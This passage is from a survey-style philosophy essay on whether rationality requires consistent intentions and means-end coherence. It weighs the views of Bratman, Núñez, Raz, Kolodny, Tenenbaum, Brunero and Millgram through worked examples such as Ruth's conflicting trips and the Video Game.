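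The probability rule is also too strict about ordinary plans. If Ruth intends to walk in the mountains all Saturday and run a fast race on Sunday, she can do both, but she would have a better chance of a fast race if she rested on Saturday. No course of action is best for both intentions, so by this rule she is incoherent. Most projects take time or money from other projects, so few people could meet this standard.

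The original rule errs in the other direction, by being too permissive. Suppose both of Ruth's trains might break down, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that the railway will divert the sea train to the mountains. Boarding the sea train might then fulfil either of her intentions, and no action guarantees either, so boarding it is optimal for both. Under the rule, her plans for the mountains and the sea become practically consistent because of a possibility that no sensible person would plan on.

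A rule that required only a reasonable chance of fulfilling each intention would handle these cases better. It would let the player aim at both targets and Ruth walk before her race, but would not let her count on a diverted train. It would also drop the first assumption, so Ann could gamble if the odds were good enough. The argument that people can be irrational despite consistent intentions is thus less secure than the argument that they can be rational despite inconsistent ones.

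Planning ahead raises a different problem. On Monday, Ruth can go to work as usual without ruling out either trip, and nothing she does that day guarantees either one. If the model covers only her choice on Monday, her two intentions are practically consistent until the trains are about to leave. But Bratman's main reason for requiring consistency was that people need to settle things early. Duijf, Broersen and Meyer deliberately leave planning over time out of their model. The natural repair is to treat each option as a full course of action from Monday to Saturday. Ruth's intentions are then inconsistent from the start, unless the railway might divert her train.

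### Intentions that defeat other ends

Núñez takes a different approach, modelled on a version of means-end coherence that covers only the means an agent believes she must *intend*. One reason for this restriction is the case of the dentist who expects to cause pain. Another is John Broome's case of someone who intends to fly to Venice tomorrow and must wake at six to do so. A neighbour's donkey wakes him at six every morning, so he need not intend to wake then. Almost all philosophers respond to such cases by rewording means-end coherence rather than rejecting it.

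Núñez makes the same change to intention consistency. In both versions, the agent intends one end, e, and also intends another, e*.

| Norm | The agent violates it if she believes that |
|---|---|
| End Consistency | if e* came about, then because of that e would not |
| End-Intention Consistency | if she now intended e*, then because of that e would not come about |

In Núñez's version of the Video Game, the game ends as soon as the player hits a target. The player believes that hitting target 2 would prevent him from hitting target 1, so he violates End Consistency if he intends to hit both. But he does not believe that *intending* to hit target 2 would prevent him from hitting target 1, since he may well miss. He therefore satisfies End-Intention Consistency.

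Suppose target 1 is so easy that the player believes he would hit it if he intended to. He then believes that intending to hit it would end the game before he could hit target 2. If he intends to hit both, he violates the new norm, and he does seem irrational, since one intention would keep him from fulfilling the other. Núñez adds that he speaks of belief only for simplicity, since a player who believes, but isn't certain, that he would hit target 1 might sensibly intend to hit both if the second shot had almost no downside.

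### Where the two norms differ

Both norms allow the player to intend both hits in the original game, at least if practical consistency uses its original decision rule. Both forbid him to intend both hits when he is certain to hit target 1. Aiming at both targets would then give him no chance of hitting target 2, so no action is optimal for both hits. Britney satisfies both norms, because intending to get a cookie leads her to gamble, which does not rule out a doughnut.

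Ann is practically inconsistent, but whether she violates Núñez's norm depends on what she believes her intentions would lead her to do. If she believes that intending to get cauliflower would make her spend her dollar on it, she violates his norm by also intending to get broccoli. If she thinks she would gamble, she may not violate it, since she might win both.

The norms also differ over large sets of intentions. In Goldstein's example, Susan intends to visit each of twenty cathedrals, though she knows that she cannot afford to visit them all. No course of action could take her to all twenty, so her intentions are practically inconsistent when the options are whole trips. But she can still satisfy Núñez's norm, because she need not believe of any two cathedrals that intending to visit one would prevent her from visiting the other. If Goldstein is right that Susan is rational, this is a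 point in favour of Núñez's norm.

Brunero describes a shopper who intends to buy each of five fruits from a farmer who will bring only four. Her intentions are practically consistent under the original rule, because going to the market and buying what is there might fulfil any one of them but isn't guaranteed to. She also satisfies the other norm, because she doesn't believe that intending to buy one fruit would stop her from getting another. If she is irrational, as Brunero thinks, neither norm explains why.

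Ruth's plans for Saturday are the most important test, since any replacement for intention consistency should still forbid them. Without the diverted train, her plans are practically inconsistent on Saturday morning, because no train could take her to both places. She violates Núñez's norm if she believes that intending to go to the sea would get her there, as most people would about a trip they could easily make. But suppose Ruth knows that she dithers when she has two plans and has no idea which train she would board. She then need not believe that either intention would defeat the other, and she satisfies his norm. She still has not settled where she is going, so her friend by the sea does not know whether to expect her.

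Núñez argues only that cases like the Video Game give no reason to reject his norm, not that everyone should accept it. Even someone who thinks that rationality consists entirely in responding to reasons could agree that rational people never violate the norm. If Ruth is sure that intending to go to the sea would keep her from the mountains, she has no evident reason to intend both trips, unless someone offers her a reward just for having the intentions.

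## The argument that tidiness of intention binds no one

Núñez's norm, like the requirement it replaces, concerns how intentions fit together. A more radical view is that there is no such requirement, because a person's reasons for each intention already account for whatever is wrong with having two that conflict. *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (Raz 2005) defends a view of this kind about means and ends, and Kolodny's *The Myth of Practical Consistency* extends it to conflicting intentions.

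### Reasons for ends and reasons for means

Raz begins with what he calls the facilitative principle. If a person has an undefeated reason to do something, meaning one that no opposing reason defeats, she also has reason to carry out any one of the plans that would put her in a position to do it, but only one. If Ruth has an undefeated reason to go to the sea, she has reason to book a train ticket. She equally has reason to ask a neighbour for a lift, but she has no reason to do both.

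The principle does not depend on what Ruth intends. Raz describes a mother, Annabel, who cares only about her career and feeds her two-year-old only when his crying disturbs her or she fears prosecution. She plainly has reason to feed him properly, and Raz thinks it would make no sense to deny that she has reason to buy the food. The same holds for things people are free not to do. Annabel may spend her evenings reading Thomas Hardy instead of Joseph Conrad, but until she chooses Hardy and borrows his novel, she has reason to get a novel by either.

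An intention alone creates no reason to take the means to what is intended. A would-be murderer does not acquire a reason to buy poison by deciding to kill someone. Broome (2005) agrees with Raz about this in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, although he disagrees with him about much else.

If the principle is right, a separate rule of means-end coherence adds little. Any good reason Ruth has to go to the sea already counts in favour of booking, and without one, her intention to go does not give her a reason to book.

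The principle has some trouble with people who will not follow through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's example of Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book. He must accept the commission to do so, but if he accepts, he will very probably never write the review. Raz holds that people have reason to follow a plan only if it has a reasonable chance of working, so he can say that Procrastinate has little or no reason to accept. He adds that someone who is certain not to do a thing has no reason to prepare for it. This is sensible for Procrastinate but awkward for Annabel. If she were certain never to feed her child, whatever was in the cupboard, she would have no reason to buy food, and her indifference would excuse her after all.

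### When someone does not take the means

People can seem irrational for neglecting the means to an end even when the end is worthless. Raz imagines a woman who intends to buy a certain car and knows she must make an offer to buy it, but has no intention of ever making one. Something has gone wrong whether or not she has any reason to own the car, so the facilitative principle cannot explain the failure.

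Raz's explanation, which he takes partly from Bratman, is that her capacity to respond to reasons is not working properly. She thinks the car is worth buying and does nothing about it, which makes her less effective as an agent. The fault lies in the process that produced her attitudes. The attitudes may still leave her better off than making an offer would have, so she need not have any reason to change them. Similarly, someone who reaches the right answer by bad arithmetic has no reason to change the answer.

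He also denies that this fault has anything special to do with means. A teacher may believe he ought to care how well he teaches, but not care. A colleague may care and believe that good teaching requires detailed comments on essays, but fail to write them. Only the colleague neglects the means to an end he has. But both are weak-willed, and Raz thinks they fall short of the same standard, which is why he calls instrumental rationality a myth.

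Someone can also intend an end without yet intending the means, and not be at fault. In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise*, a reply to critics later the same year, Raz describes a smoker who intends to give up and has come to believe that the only way is to stop altogether. He is working up the nerve but has not yet formed the intention to stop. Raz thinks he is not irrational, or not yet. A carefully worded requirement can allow for this, because it applies only when someone believes she must intend the means now, and the smoker may think next week would do. But if he went on like this for years, it would be his reasons, such as his health, that made the delay unreasonable.

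### Does wide scope avoid the problem?

Defenders of a wide-scope requirement think that they can condemn the woman with the car without giving the murderer a reason to buy poison. Raz argues that they cannot, if the requirement is supposed to give people reasons:

1. Suppose Ruth has a reason either to book a ticket or not to intend to go to the sea.
2. If she books, she does what this reason supports.
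3. People have reason to do whatever brings them into line with the reasons they have.
4. So Ruth has a reason to book.

She has this reason only because she intends to go. By the same argument, a murderer has a reason to buy poison because he intends to kill. Raz thinks this conclusion is unacceptable, even though it does not imply that the murderer ought to buy the poison, since he could give up the murder instead.

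Broome rejects the third step with an example. Someone has a reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon, and she could do so by eating the lunch in front of her or by killing herself. The third step implies that she has a reason to kill herself, which Broome thinks is plainly false. Raz quotes the example and replies that she may well have such a reason, but one so slight that it would be misleading to mention it.

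Raz's opponents can give the same answer. If a slight reason for suicide is tolerable when far better reasons oppose it, then perhaps so is a slight reason for the murderer to buy poison, and the example does not refute wide-scope requirements. Raz could insist that a requirement of rationality would have to provide more than a slight reason. But his opponents need only claim, as Kiesewetter and Worsnip do in setting their standard, that there is always *some* reason to comply.

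Raz also concludes that people have no reason to get rid of contradictions as such. When someone discovers that two of her beliefs contradict each other, she learns that one of them is false. But she already knew that some of her beliefs were false, and the contradiction does not show which, though it may help her look in the right place. Sometimes she should keep all the beliefs involved for the time being, as people do with the ancient puzzle of the heap. They believe that removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap and that a single grain is not a heap, though these beliefs together lead to a contradiction. Raz thinks the same is true of conflicts among intentions, so far as logic applies to intentions at all.

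### From means to conflicting intentions

*The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* describes Raz's objections as special cases of wider worries about coherence that Kolodny and Broome explored. Kolodny's version is an error theory, which tries to explain why people believe in a requirement that does not exist. He agrees that something is usually wrong when intentions conflict, but he thinks philosophers have mistaken its source. The person's reasons usually count against one particular attitude, and would even if nobody had ever thought of a rule against inconsistency.

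His example is someone who intends to see a comedy and intends to see a thriller, although she believes she cannot see both. Suppose the films start at the same time in different cinemas, so that setting off for one means missing the other. If she already intends to see the comedy, an intention to see the thriller puts that plan at risk without improving her chance of a good evening.

An agent may also waste the means to her ends. In an example from Raz, someone could see any of three films, two of them equally good and the third not as good. She has reason to buy a ticket for either of the two best, but not for both, and no reason to buy one for the third. If she buys tickets for both, she will throw one away. If she instead decides on one of the two but buys a ticket for the other, she has reason to change her intention, since she has already paid for the other film.

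Third, she may be undoing a decision. Perhaps she compared the films, chose the comedy because she had had a hard week, and has learned nothing new since. If she then forms an intention to see the thriller, she either ignores her decision or reopens a question she had good reason to close. In each of these cases, her reasons determine which intention she should drop.

The same approach can be used to explain means-end coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument that, applied to Ruth, goes as follows:

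1. Ruth does not intend to book a ticket, and she ought to believe that she does not.
2. She ought to believe that she will go to the sea only if she intends to book.
3. So she ought to believe that she will not go.
4. As long as that is so, she has no reason to intend to go, because the intention is pointless.
5. She has some reason not to intend to go, since intentions take up time and attention.
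6. So, as long as she does not intend to book, it is better for her not to intend to go.

The conclusion leaves open whether Ruth should intend both to take the trip and to buy the ticket. It implies only that intending to take the trip without intending to buy the ticket is never her best option. The argument also depends on the assumption that people ought to know what they do not intend, but Ruth might overlook a missing intention as easily as anything else about herself.

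The argument also compares combinations of intentions. According to the encyclopedia, this is necessary because someone's reasons for each of two intentions can depend on whether he has the other. He has less reason to intend to dry the laundry if he is going to water the garden at the same time, and intending to water the garden makes it more likely that he will. Unlike intention consistency, this link between his reasons depends on how watering the garden would actually affect the laundry, whatever he believes.

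### Three objections to the requirement

An error theory shows at most that people can do without the requirement. Kolodny also argues that accepting the requirement has unwelcome results. One is that blameless people would count as irrational, such as the player who aims at two targets and the applicant who applies to two universities. As discussed earlier, this objection depends on whether they have conflicting intentions.

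Another objection is that the requirement can conflict with an agent's reasons. Suppose the prize is large enough that the player has most reason to intend both hits. If rationality forbids this, he can be rational only by doing what he has most reason not to do, and it is hard to see why he should care about being rational in that sense. A defender could say that the player has some reason to be consistent, which the prize outweighs. But then he should not feel that he has done anything wrong by aiming at both targets, whereas Ruth would normally feel that she has to change something once she notices that she intends to be in two places at once.

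Kolodny's remaining objection is that every way of restoring coherence satisfies the requirement equally well. If snow has made the mountains dangerous, Ruth should keep her trip to the sea and cancel her trip to the mountains. But she would satisfy the requirement just as well by cancelling the sea trip and setting off into the snow. If people have reason to satisfy the requirement, then she has some reason to make that choice, and Kolodny thinks she has none.

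Defenders of coherence are less sure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who knows that she ought to give up her intention to kill her boss. She believes that she will succeed only if she intends to poison the office coffee, which she does not yet intend to do. Instead of giving up the murder, she forms that intention. Her intentions now fit together, and some philosophers think that in this respect she has satisfied a requirement. Kolodny cannot explain this by her reasons, which all count against her plan. But it is unclear how much needs explaining, since we can recognise that her plan is more orderly without thinking that this counts in its favour.

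### A tendency to be consistent

Perhaps people have reason to be *disposed* towards consistency, even if they don't always have reason to be consistent. Bratman's two-tier defence began from a similar idea. Kolodny doubts that the disposition is worth having.

His argument is a dilemma. Suppose Ruth has a bare tendency to make her intentions consistent. When she sees that her two trips conflict, the tendency leads her to drop one of them, regardless of which one her reasons support. She may drop the trip to the sea and head into the snow. Now suppose that her reasons guide the tendency, so that she drops the mountain trip because of the snow. Her sensitivity to reasons would have led her to drop it anyway, so a further tendency to be consistent is redundant.

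The first half of the dilemma leaves out one benefit. If Ruth would otherwise dither until she missed both trains, she might do better to drop either trip at random. Kolodny can reply that the prospect of a wasted day is a reason to settle on one trip, and that a person sensitive to reasons will respond to it. This is a good reply if Ruth notices that reason in time. But people who often notice only once they are on the platform might still gain from a tendency to drop one of two conflicting plans without weighing reasons.

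### Tidiness as an end in itself

Ruth might still have reason to be consistent if consistency were a final end, something worth pursuing for its own sake. Kolodny finds it incredible that "psychic tidiness" could be a final end alongside pleasure, friendship and knowledge.

A good deal of Kolodny's case rests on this intuition. Even if reasons explain what is wrong in ordinary conflicts, Ruth might still have a further, small reason to be consistent. The player's success does not rule out such a reason either, because the prize might outweigh it. To exclude even a weak reason, Kolodny needs the claim that consistency has no value of its own, and little supports that claim except the comparison with things that clearly do have such value.

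Many people will share the intuition, since few would count the consistency of their intentions among the good things in their lives. But it rules out only the idea that consistency is good in itself. Consistency could still matter because people need it to direct their own lives, or because nobody could act at all without some of it. Kolodny's remark about tidiness does not help him answer those proposals, so he has to answer them separately.

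### What Kolodny keeps

Even without the requirement, Ruth is not free to intend whatever she likes. Kolodny thinks that if she believes her reasons do not support going to the mountains, she is rationally required to give up the intention to go, whether or not she has another trip in mind. Unlike a rule against inconsistent pairs, Kolodny's rule specifies which attitude she must revise.

A conflict between intentions is still evidence that one of them is a mistake. When Ruth notices that she cannot make both trips, she should find out which intention is mistaken. She checks the forecast, concludes that the mountain trip is a bad idea, and drops it. The player in the Video Game can check his intentions in the same way. If he finds good reason to aim at each target, he can carry on.

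The requirement to follow one's own verdict is itself a demand that attitudes fit together, so an opponent may ask why Kolodny keeps it when he gives up the others. His answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Transparency Account, is that this requirement only *seems* to give people reasons. If a friend tells Ruth that it is irrational of her to keep the mountain trip, the friend is pointing out that Ruth already thinks she ought to drop it. To Ruth, that feels like a reason to drop it, but if she has misread the forecast, she has no such reason.

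This explains why the charge of irrationality bothers someone who has already reached a verdict, but it explains less about someone who has not. Before Ruth looks at the forecast, she has no view about which trip to drop, yet her intentions already seem to conflict. Kolodny can say only that she ought to form a view, and that she would then be required to follow it.

### Tenenbaum's minimalism

Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, also rejects rules that apply specifically to intentions for the future, but he does not deny that people can be practically incoherent. He thinks relying on Kolodny's wider denial would be "overkill". His minimalism traces all such incoherence to what people are doing or what they judge they should do. His model case, adapted from Anscombe, is a man who adjusts a water pipe with one hand to fill a tank while he knocks holes in it with the other. Tenenbaum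 finds it unclear why having two intentions would be incoherent if they neither lead to conduct like this nor clash with the person's judgements.

He looks for a stage at which an intention could create a requirement of its own. Suppose someone judges that she should go away in December and that several destinations would be equally good. She decides on Paris, waits for her pay, and buys a nonrefundable ticket. Before she decides, her judgement that she should go somewhere explains whatever is required of her. After she buys the ticket, the money she has spent gives her a reason to prefer Paris. An independent rule about intentions could make a difference only between the decision and the purchase.

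Tenenbaum argues that changing an intention for no reason need not be irrational. He considers a driver who expects a fork in the road where both branches are equally good. She decides in advance to turn left, but at the fork she turns right, with no particular reason for the change. It is hard to say what she has done wrong, since the right branch gets her to her destination just as well. She had a *sufficient* reason to decide on the left and an equally sufficient reason to turn right. This answers the objection that she should have turned left if she had a reason to decide on it, and should not have decided if she had none.

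Deciding in advance can still be useful. It saves the driver from having to think while impatient people wait behind her, because intentions normally last until people act on them. This works as long as her intention lasts, even if it would not be irrational for her to drop it.

If the traveller may drop her plan to go to Paris without a new reason, Tenenbaum sees no point in a rule that requires her to take the means to it. Whether she gives up the plan or just never buys the ticket, she does not go to Paris. As long as she goes to London instead, she has done as well by her own judgement.

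Harder cases arise when neither option is better but they are not exactly equal. Tenenbaum imagines Larry, who cannot rank a career as a professional footballer against staying at home with his children. He decides on football and spends $200 on a ball and net. The next day he changes his mind for no reason and decides to stay at home, which requires an instructional DVD that also costs $200. Although he seems to have wasted money through fickleness, each choice was permissible when he made it, because $200 is too little to make either life better than the other.

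Tenenbaum suspects that people call Larry irrational because they imagine him switching again and again. If he switched every week and gave away his equipment each time, he would ruin himself for nothing. That would be irrational because he needs money for almost anything he might want, and we don't need a rule about intentions to explain it. But this doesn't mean that a single switch is irrational, just as the fact that it's foolish to accept every drink at a party doesn't mean that a guest should refuse them all.

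He supports this with a variation in which Larry mishears a telephone call and believes that his team has dropped him. Larry reasonably gives up football, learns of the mistake a moment later, and decides without further thought to stay at home. He has not abandoned an intention without reason, so no rule about keeping intentions applies to him, but he has still wasted his $200. If he seems about as foolish in this version, such a rule cannot explain why he seems foolish in the original.

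These arguments concern keeping an intention over time, whereas Ruth has two intentions at once. Minimalism still implies that if on Monday she intends both trips but has done nothing about either, she will become like the man with the pipe only when she starts to pursue both. Tenenbaum also sets aside defences that appeal to human limits or to other things people want, such as coordination with others. He doubts that these would yield strict requirements, because coordination is one end among many, but his main argument does not depend on this doubt.

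### Evenly balanced reasons and a creature without the rule

Kolodny's explanation works best when one intention is a mistake. Suppose instead that the weather is fine everywhere and Ruth has equally good reason to go to the mountains and to the sea. Neither intention goes against her reasons when she considers it alone.

Some philosophers would say that an intention gives a person an extra reason to do what she intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this as a possible answer about a shopper choosing between two equally good cans of beans. If she intends to take the left one, perhaps that gives her a reason to take it. Raz rejects the general claim but allows that a worthwhile goal can strengthen a person's reasons. For someone trying to run a marathon every day in August, the run on the 20th matters much more than it would to anyone else. Neither proposal helps with Ruth,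 because she has both intentions. If each strengthens the case for its own option equally, her reasons for the two options remain equally strong.

Sometimes the order of events determines which intention to drop. If Ruth decided on the sea on Monday and told her friend, she had no good reason to add the mountains on Tuesday. If she formed both intentions together, or has forgotten which came first, Kolodny can say only that she has reason not to have both, since the second brings only costs. She then has reason to drop one, but not either one in particular. This is very close to a wide-scope requirement, except that her reason depends on the cost of keeping both.

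We can imagine a case in which having both intentions does Ruth no harm. She forms them on Monday morning, tells nobody, prepares nothing, and will have dropped one by the evening. A sceptic must say that nothing is wrong with her in the meantime, which a defender of consistency will find hard to believe. The sceptic's best answer is that intentions which guide no planning and rule nothing out hardly count as intentions. Once they start to do these things, they interfere with each other and she has reason not to have both. If so, the sceptic and the defender will seldom disagree about whether Ruth should change her plans, though they will still disagree about why.

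Kolodny asks what one would have to put into a creature to make it think and act well. Suppose it forms beliefs in response to evidence and intentions in response to reasons, and revises any attitude it judges its reasons do not support. Its intentions would usually be consistent even without a separate aversion to conflict, because its reasons would usually not support conflicting ones. The creature would aim at both targets in the Video Game, where a person with such an aversion would give up one.

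In Ruth's position, with two equally good trips, the creature's reasons would not favour either one, so it would also need to be able to pick one arbitrarily and keep to that choice long enough to book a ticket. But it would not need an aversion to inconsistency, because once it had picked the sea, it would have no reason to intend the mountains as well.

Bratman could object that this creature has a lot of thinking to do. If it had little time, it would benefit from a filter of admissibility like the one he describes in human planners. Kolodny could allow the creature such a filter to save effort, provided it can switch the filter off when the reasons for two conflicting plans are as clear as the player's.

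## What could give an agent reason to be coherent

Kolodny may be right that consistent intentions are not worth having for their own sake, but Ruth could still have reason to keep hers consistent if something else she has reason to care about depends on it. Bratman's two-tier defence relied on the fact that consistent planners generally do better, but that gives her no reason to be consistent when inconsistent plans would obviously work out well. Nor does she have reason to become coherent just because doing so might display a virtue. Brunero, in *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance*, recalls Kolodny's reply that a mafioso has no reason to commit a crime just because it might display courage.

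### Knowing where one stands

Bratman's later answer is that people need consistent plans to govern themselves. A person governs herself when she directs her own thought and action, rather than being driven by something like a craving. Bratman explains this through her attitudes, without imagining a little person inside her who does the directing. Some of her attitudes, such as her policies about what to give weight to, represent where she stands, and she governs herself when they guide what she does. The idea of where a person stands comes from Frankfurt, and it is central to *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman 2017), as it is to Bratman's earlier work.

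Applied to Ruth, the argument of *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance*, which Bratman published in 2009, runs as follows:

1. Ruth has reason to govern her own life.
2. She governs herself on a question only if there is a place where she stands on it, because self-governance consists in her stand guiding what she thinks and does.
3. She intends to go to the sea and also intends to go to the mountains, which she believes would rule out the sea. One intention includes the trip to the sea in her plans and the other excludes it, so there is no fact about where she stands on it.
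4. She therefore cannot govern herself on this question while she has both intentions.
5. So she has reason not to have both.

Bratman makes the same argument about means and ends. If Ruth intends to go to the sea and knows this requires her to intend now to book a ticket, but she does not intend to book one, her plans do not clearly settle whether she is for or against the trip.

Consistency is supposed to be part of governing oneself, not just a means to it. If so, Ruth has a reason to be consistent whenever she could govern herself, however her plans would turn out. This reason also does not depend on valuing a tidy mind, since many people who do not value one still want to run their own lives.

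Kolodny objects that Ruth can become consistent without governing herself any better. Suppose she notices the conflict and drops both trips, but has no idea what to do instead. Her intentions no longer conflict, but she still hasn't settled where she stands on what to do on Saturday.

Bratman can reply that consistency is only one part of self-governance, so it need not be enough by itself. A violinist who wants to play well has to tune her violin, although tuning it makes no music. But if she is going to put the violin straight back in its case, it is doubtful that she has any reason to tune it. The example of Professor Procrastinate, who would never write the review he had agreed to write, raises the same doubt. Because of this example, Brunero uses the cautious principle that if someone ought to achieve an end, she ought to take any means that is both necessary *and sufficient* for it.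 Consistency is not sufficient for self-governance, so this principle does not lead to Bratman's conclusion.

Bratman claims only that Ruth has some reason to be consistent, not that she ought to be, all things considered. Even so, Kolodny's objection suggests that her reason is to settle how to spend Saturday, rather than to be consistent. Settling it will make her consistent, because she cannot settle on the sea while still intending to go to the mountains. She would also settle it by deciding to stay at home and dropping both trips.

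### An intention that cannot be changed

Kieran Setiya raises a different problem in *Cognitivism about Instrumental Reason* (2007). He imagines a smoker who intends to smoke and believes that he will smoke only if he intends to buy a pack of cigarettes. The smoker can change neither the intention nor the belief.

1. Suppose the smoker ought to be means-end coherent.
2. Since he cannot give up his end or his belief, he can become coherent only by intending to buy a pack, and intending to buy one would be enough.
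3. If he ought to do something, he ought to take a means that is both necessary and sufficient for it.
4. So he ought to intend to buy a pack.

The conclusion seems false, because being unable to give up a harmful intention should not oblige anyone to pursue it. The wide-scope reading was supposed to prevent such results by leaving the agent several ways to comply, but the smoker has only one left. Conflicting plans create the same problem. If Ruth could not give up her intention to set off into the snow, or her belief that the trips conflict, she could become consistent only by cancelling her safe trip to the sea.

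Brunero argues that the problem would remain even if an attitude the smoker cannot revise is not really an intention. We could call it a "schmintention", but it would still end the smoker's deliberation and guide his actions, and he could still fail to intend the means needed to carry it out.

Bratman accepts that the smoker breaches a genuine requirement but denies that the smoker has reason to comply with it. He thinks a person has a reason of self-governance only if she can govern herself. In his view, something like a compulsion prevents the smoker from governing himself about smoking, which would make the first premise false.

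This answer is principled, but it means people only *normally* have a reason to be coherent. Means-end coherence would then fail Kiesewetter and Worsnip's standard, which allows no exceptions.

Brunero also doubts that the answer covers every case. Suppose the smoker cannot change his intention because someone is secretly ready to stop him if he tries, but he never tries. He thinks about how to get cigarettes, decides to buy a pack, and buys one. He seems to be governing himself, though for a harmful end, so Bratman's condition does not remove his reason to be coherent. Bratman could say that a person who cannot revise his intention is not governing himself, whether or not he tries to revise it. But it would then be hard to explain how the hidden guard prevents the smoker from governing himself, since he thinks and acts exactly as he would have without one.

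### Incoherent but not undecided

Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but is wholly on the side of resisting it, so he knows where he stands. Brunero argues that someone with incoherent plans can also know where he stands. In his example, he intends to propose changes to his department's graduate programme and believes that he must send his colleagues a draft before the meeting, but he gets distracted and never intends to write one. He is furious with himself. The changes reflect his deepest values, and he has policies of giving them weight when he decides what to do. His plans are incoherent, yet he is clearly in favour of the changes. If so, Bratman's argument does not show that self-governance gives him a reason to be coherent.

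Bratman considers only the planning attitudes directly concerned with the end, and Brunero asks why the rest of a person's psychology should not count. He suggests that the argument might be repaired by holding that self-governance requires people to act on their stand as well as have one, since means-end incoherence stops them from acting on it. This fits the professor, who gets nowhere with the changes because he never intends to write the draft. It would also fit Ruth if she were wholeheartedly in favour of the sea but still intended to go to the mountains. But the repaired argument seems much closer to Raz's view that such people are ineffective agents.

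Brunero's other objection is that Bratman's argument implies that people have too many reasons. For example, Sally is deciding whether to become a philosopher. She would find the work fulfilling, but a job in Silicon Valley would let her give far more to charities she cares about. She identifies with both concerns, and she neither prefers one career nor likes them equally. There may be no clear answer to where she stands. Bratman's argument would then imply that she has a reason to stop being ambivalent, although she does not seem irrational.

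Frankfurt would accept this result, since he thought that ambivalent people defeat their own purposes. Brunero replies that Sally can choose philosophy and succeed at it while still having mixed feelings. Perhaps she would pursue it more effectively if she were wholehearted, but it can be rational to take less effective means to an end. For example, getting rid of some administrators might be the most effective way for Brunero to change college policy, but he is not irrational to lobby the faculty senate instead.

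Kiesewetter makes a similar objection. If everyone had reason to take a stand, people would have reason to decide about every possible action, including ones they will never have occasion to consider. Brunero thinks Bratman can reply that people need to take a stand only on questions likely to affect what they do. Someone with no plans to visit northern Maine need not decide on the best route through it. This reply does not help Bratman with Sally's case, since her choice of career obviously affects what she does.

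Bratman might say that Sally has a reason to be wholehearted, but a slight one that other reasons outweigh. Brunero points out that this would make it hard to explain why requirements of coherence seem so strict. According to Broome, someone who breaches such a requirement definitely fails to do something she ought to do. A reason strong enough to explain that strictness in Ruth's case would also be strong in Sally's, unless something about ambivalence weakens it.

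Both of Brunero's objections might be answered by a narrower view, on which where a person stands depends only on what she plans. On this view, once Sally has decided to go to graduate school and planned accordingly, she stands for philosophy, whatever she still feels about charity. Before that, she has no stand, but it isn't absurd to say that she has reason to make up her mind before the application deadline. The professor has no clear stand on the changes, because his plans do not fit together. But Bratman would have to explain why plans alone should settle where people stand when their values and their policies for deliberation also represent their point of view. It would seem strange to say the professor is undecided about something he cares about so much.

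### Governing oneself over time

Plans take time to carry out, so Bratman also asks what it is to govern oneself over time. His example is Sartre's young man in wartime, who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, two duties he cannot compare. The young man decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. Each decision rests on something he values, so he seems to govern himself at each time. But Bratman thinks that by switching, he governs himself less well over time than if he had kept to his original decision.

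To explain why, Bratman compares one person at different times with people who act together. When two people paint a house together, each intends that they paint it, partly by way of the other's intention, and they make their detailed plans fit. Similarly, someone might decide in the morning how she will answer certain questions at an evening interview. She expects to act through the intention she will have that evening, and when the time comes, she sees herself as following through on her decision and fills in the details to fit. The parallel is only partial, since what happens in the evening cannot affect the morning. When the young man changes his mind, he breaks this connection by not carrying on what he began.

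Temptation is harder to explain. Suppose someone decides in the morning to have only one drink at a party. She knows that at the party she will think it better to drink more, and that she will regret it afterwards if she does. If she keeps her resolution, she acts against her judgement at the time. If she drinks more, her action no longer fits her earlier plan. She seems unable to govern herself either way, although willpower is usually thought to be a clear case of self-governance.

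Bratman's solution is that she may also have the end of governing herself over time. If this end matters enough to her, it changes her standpoint at the party, and she comes to favour stopping at one drink. He insists that self-governance is worth wanting, so this end is more than a concern for mental tidiness across time. It doesn't commit her to every earlier plan. In the toxin puzzle, she would later regret having drunk the toxin, whereas after the party she would be glad to have kept her resolution. Bratman thinks that a plan's time span includes such later reflection, so drinking the toxin would not connect her with her later self in the right way.

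Bratman explains that to have an end is roughly to care about something at least partly for its own sake, and that people commonly have ends they know they cannot all achieve. The end of self-governance therefore need not prevail over others, and at some parties the desire for another drink will matter more.

This account does not directly contradict Tenenbaum's view of the driver who decides to turn left and then turns right for no particular reason. She may have governed herself slightly less well over time, but it is hard to see why she should mind. The young man has more reason to mind, since he might never do much for either his mother or his country if he keeps changing his mind. But like the case against Larry's switching every week, this is only a reason to avoid repeated shuffling.

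### People who do not want to govern themselves

If Ruth doesn't care whether she governs herself, Bratman's argument seems to depend on whether she has reason to do so anyway. Millgram doubts that many people rank self-governance highly. Readers of romances and thrillers often long for passion or danger to sweep them away. People have children or take jobs with capricious employers, knowing this will make their lives harder to plan, and they use mobile phones to rearrange their days from minute to minute.

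Millgram also suspects that the argument begs the question against Raz. If self-governance matters because it is one of Ruth's ends, the argument infers that she has a reason to be coherent from the fact that coherence serves that end. Raz denies that having an end gives anyone a reason to pursue what serves it, and would deny this even if coherence were part of the end. If self-governance matters because it is valuable, the argument avoids this problem, but Millgram finds that Bratman asserts its value without arguing for it.

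In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman treats reasons as depending on an agent's ends. He concedes that a thing's value doesn't by itself put people under rational pressure to make it their end, because there are too many goods for one life. But he argues that agents who already plan and can govern themselves over time are under special pressure to adopt self-governance as an end. According to Millgram, Bratman thinks this end holds planning agency together like a keystone. But someone who doubts that coherence is required will probably also doubt that she must adopt an end because it fits well with the rest of her psychology.

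Millgram describes a battalion commander who lets his superiors decide what he should do. They rightly expect him to make consistent plans for carrying out his orders. If he planned to send the same troops to two places at once, he would seem to be making the same mistake as Ruth, and it should have the same explanation. Bratman could reply that the commander still governs *how* he carries out the orders. This is true, but we can see what is wrong with his plans without knowing how much he values that independence.

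Millgram therefore prefers another reading of Bratman. Perhaps a planner has to be coherent for there to be any fact about what she has concluded or decided. Coherence would then be a precondition for asking what is rational for her, whether or not she wants to be coherent. Millgram notes that Bratman resists arguments of this kind because he thinks there can be agents who do not plan. Christine Korsgaard develops a more ambitious version that applies to all agents.

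### Unity and action

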